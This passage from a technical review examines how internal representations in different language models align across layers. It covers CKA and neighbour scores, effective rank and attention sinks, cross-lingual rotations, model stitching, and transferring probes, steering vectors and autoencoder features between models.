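The way layers are paired can create or hide a trend in alignment with depth. If one model develops a representation 40 per cent of the way through and another does so at 55 per cent, comparing both at 40 per cent gives a low score, but searching for the best match pairs the right layers. Wolfram and Schein's search therefore tends to flatten the trend. Searching also inflates the scores a little, but this should hardly matter because the chance level is 0.005.

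Differences between two models can also build up towards the end in activations, which depend on all the layers before them, but towards the beginning in J-space vectors, which depend on all the layers after them. J-space agreement could therefore rise with depth even if the activations were equally similar throughout. This fits Murphy and Brostow's comparison of video classifiers from different families, in which J-space agreement rose with depth while agreement between activations fell.

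Tokenizers probably matter most near the two ends of a model. The first layers still mostly represent the current token, and the last layers represent the prediction of the next one. If two models' tokenizers split a text differently, both the current and next tokens can differ between the models. This may be one reason Herbst and colleagues never found the best agreement in a final layer. Gorbett and Jana's test gives the opposite result because it favors the information about the next token that the final layer holds.

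Neighbour overlap and CKA are on different scales, so comparing 0.5 on one with 0.78 on the other does not show which pair of models is more alike.

### Why layers do not match one to one

The layers of models with different depths cannot all match one to one, and the mismatch varies with depth. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers matched almost one to one, while a long run of Llama's middle layers corresponded to only a few of Mistral's. The late layers all resembled one another, so corresponding layers stood out less.

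Some of this follows from the residual stream, since adjacent layers share most of what has accumulated in it. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out how similar layers would be if every update had the same covariance and were uncorrelated with the others. After ℓ layers, the covariance of the stream would be ℓ times that of one update. The covariance between layer ℓ and a later layer m would also be ℓ times as large, because they share the first ℓ updates. Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

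CKA(ℓ, m) = ℓ² / (ℓ × m) = ℓ/m

Layers 2 and 4 would score 0.5, but layers 24 and 28 would score 0.86. Late layers therefore get high similarity scores even when each one adds something entirely new.

Gahtan and colleagues define a model's effective depth, which equals 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. For L layers with uncorrelated updates, effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. They measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages, averaging each layer's vectors over the tokens of a passage. In models with at least 7 billion parameters, effective depth ranged from 1.15 to 2.30, so average CKA ranged from 0.87 down to 0.43. In fifteen of the sixteen models, the layers were more similar to each other than uncorrelated updates would make them, mainly because real updates are correlated. Gahtan and colleagues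 caution that a low effective depth does not mean the model leaves layers unused.

If adjacent layers are so similar, matching each one to a single layer in another model makes little sense. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) let a network learn the correspondence. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of the target model from a weighted average of all the source model's layers. The weights are positive, sum to one and can change with the input. A linear map and a small neural network, both shared by all layers, then convert the average into the target's space.

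Sudakov and colleagues trained a network to predict one model's last-token vectors from a weighted combination of another model's layers. They did this for every ordered pair of seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights moved steadily deeper into the source model as the target layer got deeper, but the weights for each target layer were spread across a band of adjacent source layers. They compared this with a version of the same network that used only the source layer at the same relative depth, scoring both by how well the predicted vectors retrieved the right match.

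| Models | Same relative depth | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Restricting the learned map to one or a few source layers lowered every retrieval score. Using more layers therefore improves prediction, but the bands are weaker evidence about which layers perform the same function. If layers 12 and 13 had identical vectors, any division of weight between them would give the same result. An average over similar layers could also predict better just because it contains less noise.

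A separate linear regression for each pair of layers did worse, at 0.54 to 0.63. That comparison favours MATCHA because the training set has only 1,030 conversations, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of these models. With so few conversations, many directions of the regression map are undetermined, as with rotations.

### Does alignment fall where effective rank falls?

The studies above report agreement by layer but not the effective rank of the same matrices, so they don't show whether the two change together. The causes of low rank still lead to predictions, which depend on the form of the activation matrix. The table gives the expected change in ordinary CKA at layers where a dominant direction lowers the rank.

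| Activation matrix | Sink tokens | Oversized coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, one text or many | Close to 1 if both models have the same sinks, close to 0 if not | Lower, unless the coordinates vary together |
| One average per text | Higher if texts differ in length, otherwise little change | Lower, unless the coordinates vary together |
| Last tokens | No change | Lower, unless the coordinates vary together |

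A sink contributes less to the average of a longer text. Both models process the same texts, so if sinks dominate both matrices of averages, the dominant direction in each mostly reflects text length, and the two are almost perfectly correlated. Alignment would then rise where effective rank falls, without any change in how the models represent content.

If the middle layers instead discard detail, as the information-bottleneck account of the compression valley holds, the effect should also appear in last-token matrices. Its direction is harder to predict because models would become more alike if they discarded the same details and less alike otherwise.

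The evidence on whether alignment follows dimension across depth is indirect. Wolfram and Schein found that neighbour agreement stayed level across depth in last-token matrices. Chun and colleagues found that the dimension of such a matrix in a Llama 3 model generally rose towards the middle layers and then fell. These results suggest that neighbour agreement does not closely follow dimension when the matrix leaves out the sink, although the two studies used different texts and mostly different models. Wolfram and Schein also cite a 2025 paper by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues on a high-dimensional phase in language models. That phase could coincide with a change in alignment, but high dimension by one measure does not guarantee a high effective rank.

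Murphy and Brostow's clipping result supports the prediction for oversized coordinates, since limiting extreme values raised agreement from 0.76 to 0.88. They also tested the effect of a dominant direction more directly. In one version of their J-space comparison, they weighted each direction by how much the model's activations vary along it on real text, then removed the direction with the most variance. Debiased CKA in late layers was 0.91 both before and after the removal, so agreement in those layers does not depend on a single dominant direction.

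Some well-aligned layers are also far from rank one. Herbst and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each layer, up to 40 per cent of the variance, and most language models' agreement with an image model stayed the same or improved slightly. In a nearly rank-one layer, keeping so little variance would leave a single direction, and they found that agreement collapsed under compression that strong.

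Comparisons between layers of one model show how much a first token with a long vector can distort a profile. In Gemma-3-12b, the first token's vector becomes much longer than the others at layer 7. With that token included in the averages, Gahtan and colleagues' figures imply an average CKA of 0.43 between layers. The average rose to between 0.70 and 0.88 when they scaled all token vectors to the same length or removed the strongest directions. Layers with and without a long first-token vector had looked different even though their other content was similar. Two models whose sinks form at different depths could look different for the same reason.

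Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B would make a good test of whether sinks control CKA. Shi and colleagues find that massive activations start at layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models also share a tokenizer, according to Gorbett and Jana's figures for two other sizes, so every token has an exact partner. A researcher could run both models on the same texts, build a matrix of all tokens for each layer, and compute each layer's effective rank and the CKA between every pair of layers across the two models. If sinks control CKA, the grid of scores should have sharp edges at layers 4 and 7 instead of a diagonal. CKA would be close to 0 where only one model has a sink and close to 1 where both do.

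The researcher could then delete the sink rows from the same matrices, without changing either model, and recompute effective rank and alignment. The edges should disappear. If alignment still fell where the effective rank of the remaining tokens fell, low rank would be related to alignment in ordinary tokens too. Rank and alignment both change gradually with depth, so they could be correlated by accident in a single pair of models, and the test would need several pairs whose effective rank falls at different depths. It would also need a neighbour score alongside CKA to check that the result does not depend on a few strong directions.

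## How many dimensions two models share, and whether behaviour transfers

Effective rank describes the activations of a single model. Two models share a dimension if a linear map can predict the position along some direction in one model from the activations of the other. The number of shared dimensions can differ greatly from either model's effective rank, and neither quantity determines whether a vector from one model will change the behaviour of the other.

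### Counting shared dimensions

Whitening gives a way to count shared dimensions. After whitening, each pair of directions has a correlation ρ, and ρ² is the share of variance that one model predicts in the other. The sum of the ρ² is therefore a count of shared dimensions. For two models of width 1,024:

| Effective rank of each model | Correlations | Shared dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | All 1,024 equal 1 | 1,024 |
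| 1,024 | Ten equal 1, the rest 0 | 10 |
| 1,024 | All 1,024 equal 0.1 | 10.2 |

The last two rows have almost the same count, although one pair of models matches perfectly in a few directions and the other matches weakly in all of them. The count is also far too high when the data has few rows, because whitening then makes even unrelated models match perfectly.

Chen and colleagues match layers by a related score, the average correlation after discarding each model's weakest directions. Researchers more often test agreement between models by retrieval, or by inserting mapped vectors into the second model. Both tests can succeed even when the models share only a small part of their dimensions.

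### A rotation between models of different languages

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared nine Goldfish models that had no training text in common, each trained on 1,000 MB of text in a single language. The models share a design (125 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768), but each has its own vocabulary. In samples from the eight non-English corpora, at most 0.1 per cent of lines were in English.

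For each of the 36 language pairs, Zhou and colleagues ran about 5,000 translated sentences through both models and fitted maps on 80 per cent of them. They represented each sentence by a weighted average over its tokens, giving later tokens more weight. This also limits the effect of a sink, because the first token in a 30-token sentence gets a weight of 1/465 instead of 1/30.

They then mapped each held-out sentence and checked whether the vector closest by cosine similarity in the other model belonged to its translation. The table gives averages for the final layer. The larger pool adds the training sentences as wrong answers.

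| Map | Retrieval | Retrieval, larger pool | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.000 | 2.258 |
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.689 |
| Affine | 0.814 | 0.663 | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 0.809 | 0.643 | 0.456 |

For every language pair, the rotation retrieved more translations than the affine map, but the affine map had the lower squared error. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval depends on angles, which a rotation preserves and an affine map can distort.

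Retrieval was best in layers 6 to 8. From the larger pool, the rotation retrieved 98.1 per cent of translations from English to French at layer 8, and 98.7 per cent from English to Russian at layer 6. CKA between the English and French models hardly changed across layers, so here too, how similarity varies with depth depends on the measure.

High retrieval does not require many shared dimensions. Suppose two models share k whitened directions, each with correlation ρ. The dot product between a mapped sentence and its true translation averages kρ, while the largest of N dot products with wrong sentences is about √(2k ln N). These are equal when

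k = 2 ln N / ρ²

The English–French test set has 1,173 sentences. With ρ = 0.5, the true translation would rank first about half the time if the models shared 57 directions in this way, and nearly always if they shared 150. The retrieval scores are therefore compatible with moderate agreement in only about a fifth of the 768 dimensions.

### Does the leftover error have structure?

The difference between the rotated vectors and the target's real vectors is large. At layer 8, its overall size (the square root of the summed squared entries) is 79 to 93 per cent of the target's own, so the rotation explains only 14 to 38 per cent of the target's squared length. Zhou and colleagues analysed this leftover for English paired with four other languages:

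| Target | Effective rank of target | Effective rank of leftover | Leftover outside target's top 10 directions | Outside top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 67 | 246 | 93% | 73% |
| Russian | 45 | 202 | 93% | 73% |
| Chinese | 43 | 180 | 91% | 69% |
| Arabic | 53 | 147 | 88% | 68% |

Across all layers, the leftover's effective rank is typically three to six times the target's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the leftover contains no concentrated structure for a more flexible map to fit, and that this is why the affine map and the neural network do not improve retrieval.

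On held-out sentences at the final layer, the affine map's squared error is 36 per cent lower than the rotation's, which contradicts the broader reading of this claim. A linear map can therefore predict a good part of what the rotation gets wrong. A high effective rank rules out a repair confined to a few directions, but an affine map could still reduce the error because it can adjust all 768 directions at once.

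Unless Zhou and colleagues centred the data first, some of the improvement may come from the affine map's constant term, which the rotation lacks. Shrinkage could account for much of the rest, because regression shortens uncertain predictions and a rotation does not. The rotation's excess length would be spread over many directions, mostly outside the target's strongest ones, which matches the table. The affine map can remove this excess without containing more information about the sentence, which would also explain why its lower error does not improve retrieval.

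Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the remaining error may have no functional effect because it lies in directions the model does not use. However, their analysis measures where activations vary, and later layers can respond strongly to a direction with little variance. Testing whether the error matters requires an intervention on the second model.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

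For that test, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a model's internal vectors with others while it runs. They gave the English model "The capital of France is" and the German model the same sentence in German about another country. They replaced the German model's residual-stream vector at the country's name with the rotated English vector for "France", at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. The patch succeeded if it raised the German model's probability of "Paris".

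The experiment used 30 countries, which make 870 ordered pairs, and patched from English into French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models. The rotated vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of pairs. Vectors from the target model itself, which set a ceiling for any map, succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors succeeded less often. The rotations worked on single words in the middle of a prompt even though they were derived from whole-sentence averages.

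"Success" is a weak criterion, because the French capital only has to become more likely, not the most likely answer. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer separately for each language, from layers 1 to 8, to favour the conditions they were testing. With the start fixed at layer 2, the English-to-German rate for capitals was 80 per cent instead of 85. They tested six other relations with the same fixed start, including these:

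| Relation | Pairs | German vectors | Rotated English vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |

In the continent row, the rotated vectors succeeded only slightly more than half the time, but random vectors almost never did, so 50 per cent is not a reliable chance level.

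The experiment lacks a control that patches in a rotated vector for a third country. Overwriting the original country with any other country could make every remaining capital more likely, including the one being scored. Random vectors do not test this, since they may not represent a country at all. If patching in "Spain" raised the probability of Paris as often as patching in "France", the rotation would be transferring the information that the vector represents a country, but not which country.

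The affine map failed a stricter version of the test, raising the original country's capital more than the new country's. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the map made the vectors too long. That is plausible, because they fitted the map on averages and applied it to single tokens, which vary more. A rotation cannot cause this problem because it preserves a vector's length. Rescaling the affine map's output to a normal length would show whether its direction was also wrong.

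### Stitching two models together

Model stitching runs the first layers of one model, maps the resulting vectors into another model's space, and runs that model's remaining layers on them. Because this transfers everything at a layer instead of one word, it tests middle layers more fairly than Gorbett and Jana's output-head method.

Chen and colleagues measured the next-token loss of stitched pairs on web text. Lower is better.

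| Stitch | First model alone | Second model alone | Stitched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, layer 3, to 160M, layer 4 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4, to 70M, layer 3 | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6, to medium, layer 10 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 10, to small, layer 6 | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20, to 9B, layer 33 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |
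| Gemma-2 9B, layer 33, to 2B, layer 20 | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. The stitch from GPT-2 small to medium fits this conclusion, since it predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small. The other five stitches are worse than either model alone, so the maps must also lose or distort something that the second model needs. In the Gemma pairs, the sink could be part of the problem. The maps' training data excluded special tokens, which would include the beginning-of-sequence token, and a badly mapped sink could disrupt attention in every later layer.

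Chen and colleagues also mapped each model's vectors into the other's space and back. For GPT-2 medium, this raised the loss only from 2.77 to 2.81. But the round trip doesn't use GPT-2 small's activations, and the two maps were explicitly trained to invert each other. The result shows that 768 dimensions can hold most of the information GPT-2 medium needs at layer 10, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small uses those dimensions in the same way.

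### Maps of limited rank

If two models share few dimensions, a map between them might work better if it used only those dimensions. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that capabilities correspond to directions in a low-dimensional subspace and that a linear map can carry these directions between models. They call this the Master Key Hypothesis.

To obtain such a direction, they subtract one version of a model's activations from another, for example with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They then collect last-token vectors from both models for n unlabelled questions, where n is far smaller than either model's width. They keep the k leading singular directions of each matrix, V_A and V_B, and fit a k × k matrix W between the two sets of coordinates by least squares. With vectors as rows, a direction v becomes

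v V_A W V_Bᵀ

The method discards any part of v outside the first model's k leading directions. With k = 1, it maps every v onto the same line, so the mapped vectors for reasoning and politeness would differ only in sign and length. The method does not centre its matrices, so that line may mostly reflect the average activation.

At the other extreme, when k = n, the map fits all n questions perfectly even if the two models are unrelated or the questions are mismatched. A useful k has to lie between these limits, but it cannot be found from the error on the fitting questions. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose k, n and the strength of the intervention by performance on a separate development set.

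The method adds a mapped direction at every layer of the target model, taking each one from the layer at the same relative depth in the source model. A step-by-step reasoning direction from Qwen1.5-14B raised Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent. The instruction-tuned 7B model scored 18.2 per cent when prompted to reason. A mathematical reasoning direction from Qwen3-4B-Base raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy on the mathematics questions in AGIEval from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the post-trained 14B model.

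A rank-limited map can therefore preserve useful directions. But the gains do not show that the models share only k dimensions, because the map discards anything outside its leading directions, whether or not the models share it.

### How a good map can lose a steering vector

A map's overall fit depends on the variance of ordinary activations, but a steering vector can point in any direction. In the width-1,024 example, a map that reproduces only the dominant direction explains 99.5 per cent of the variance, but it sends a steering vector that lies entirely in the weak directions to zero.

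The loss is harder to notice when the steering vector has a small component along the dominant direction. For example, if a steering vector of length 1 has components of 0.1 along the dominant direction and 0.995 along a weak one, a ridge penalty of 1 per cent of the top variance shrinks them to 0.099 and 0.0005.

Researchers usually rescale a mapped vector before adding it. Here, rescaling restores the vector's length but leaves it pointing almost exactly along the dominant direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to the correct vector. Adding it therefore steers the second model at full strength in the wrong direction. A rotation would preserve the weak component's length, but might turn that component the wrong way if the fit in the weak directions is noisy.

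Language steering may be a real case. Chen and colleagues computed vectors that make Gemma-2 models answer in a given language and moved them between layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 33 of the 9B model. The table gives the percentage of 163 prompts answered in the target language.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
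| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Latvian | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average of 20 languages | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

Chen and colleagues divide the transferred vector's success rate by that of the model's own vector and cap the ratio at 1. Most languages then fall near 0 or 1, which makes transfer look all-or-nothing. The raw rates are less clear-cut, with intermediate results for Swedish and Greek. French has a ratio of 1 in the 9B model mainly because that model's own French vector hardly works, and Latvian counts as a failure there although neither vector works.

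Transfer succeeded more often for languages that are common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection on which Chen and colleagues fitted the maps. Text in a rare language contributes almost nothing to the squared error, so a map can have a low error overall and still get that language's direction wrong, even if the direction is strong in text written in that language. The two models may also represent rare languages less similarly. Refitting the maps on equal amounts of text in all 20 languages would help separate these explanations.

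### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

A steering vector is a difference between two activation vectors, so it moves forward through the map and the constant cancels. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, and moving it requires the map in the other direction. With M_AB for the linear part of the map from model A to model B, and M_BA for the map back:

steering vector: v → v M_AB

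probe: w → w M_BAᵀ

The second rule follows from scoring a vector b of model B with model A's probe. Mapping b to A gives b M_BA plus a constant. Its score is then b M_BA wᵀ plus a constant, which is the same as scoring b directly with w M_BAᵀ.

Suppose model B's vectors are the same as model A's except that the first coordinate is ten times as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), which cancels the enlargement. The two results are 79 degrees apart. If the models have equal width and the map between them is a rotation, M_BA is the transpose of M_AB, and both rules give the same vector.

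In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules between models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B (layer 14 of 32), Qwen3.5-9B (layer 14 of 32) and Gemma-3-12B (layer 21 of 48). They fitted ridge maps on last-token vectors from 12,800 texts unrelated to the two concepts they tested, truthfulness and sentiment. With six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, there were twelve cases.

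Within each model, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. The best probes gave less weight to directions along which examples of the same class varied widely. They distinguished the two classes almost perfectly, but for truthfulness they steered the model only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the difference between the class averages did.

Probes transferred between models kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target probe's above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from the performance score, which cannot rise much above the target's 0.96 to 0.98. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and did better than the steering vectors in nine of the 12 cases. Some of the loss in steering may also be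 due to the maps, which explained only 13 to 47 per cent of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48 to 70 per cent on neutral text.

The clearest evidence about weaker directions comes from Gemma, where the difference between class averages barely separates the classes (it scores about 0.6, and chance is 0.5). Discounting the high-variance directions raises the score above 0.95, so much of the usable information must lie outside them. Probes from Llama and Qwen still kept 86 to 91 per cent of their performance when applied to Gemma, so the three families must share more than their dominant directions, at least for these concepts.

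Successful steering does not show that two models use the same direction. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet steered Gemma about 70 per cent as strongly as that vector did. Sadeghi and Becker also tried a rotation, but only for probes. It matched the ridge maps in ten cases and did worse in the two that mapped sentiment into Gemma. They did not test whether it would steer better than the ridge maps.

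A sparse autoencoder needs both rules because its encoder directions detect features and its decoder directions write them back. Chen and colleagues move the encoder with one map and the decoder with the other. Without further training, the share of variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained rises from 11 to 39 per cent between GPT-2 small and medium, from 17 to 52 per cent between the Pythia models, and from 21 to 42 per cent between the Gemma models. Part of this increase arises because the transferred copy can read and write only as many dimensions as the smaller model has.

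In the GPT-2 pair, features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. This difference isn't visible in an average score for the whole autoencoder.

### Within families and across them

Models in one family usually share a tokenizer and similar training data, so transfer between them should be easier than transfer between families, but the evidence does not allow a direct comparison.

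| Study | Models | What moved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same family | Language steering vectors | From no effect to nearly the full effect |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Same family | Reasoning directions | Large gains on two mathematics tests |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same design, different languages | Single facts | 66–85% success, ceiling 76–98% |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Different families | Steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment | 44–93% of the target's own effect |

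Transfer between model families was not clearly worse than transfer within one. A Greek vector barely worked when moved between two Gemma-2 models, while a sentiment vector from Llama steered Qwen almost as well as Qwen's own. But the studies used different concepts, maps and measures of success, and a language absent from the text used to fit the map is harder to transfer than sentiment. Zhou and colleagues' transfer of facts is also closer to a within-family result than it appears, since all the Goldfish models share an architecture and training recipe. They also compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups, but measured only CKA, which averaged 0.71 against 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

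*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence across model families. It maps labelled autoencoder features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B into GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Ministral and Llama 3.1 models. For example, mapping a Gemma feature labelled as chess terminology led to units that respond to text about chess in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, at layers 3, 19 and 25. The paper compares five kinds of map, including linear regression, and reports that a rotation did best at both finding features and steering.

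That agrees with the retrieval results for the Goldfish models, but the maps differ. Puri and colleagues map one model's activations to another's autoencoder features. Because tokenizers differ between models, they keep only the largest value each coordinate reaches in a text. If the first token is included, a sink's extreme positive values would appear in every row of a residual-stream matrix. The rotation's success across families may therefore depend on how well their preprocessing removes these values, as well as on what the models share.
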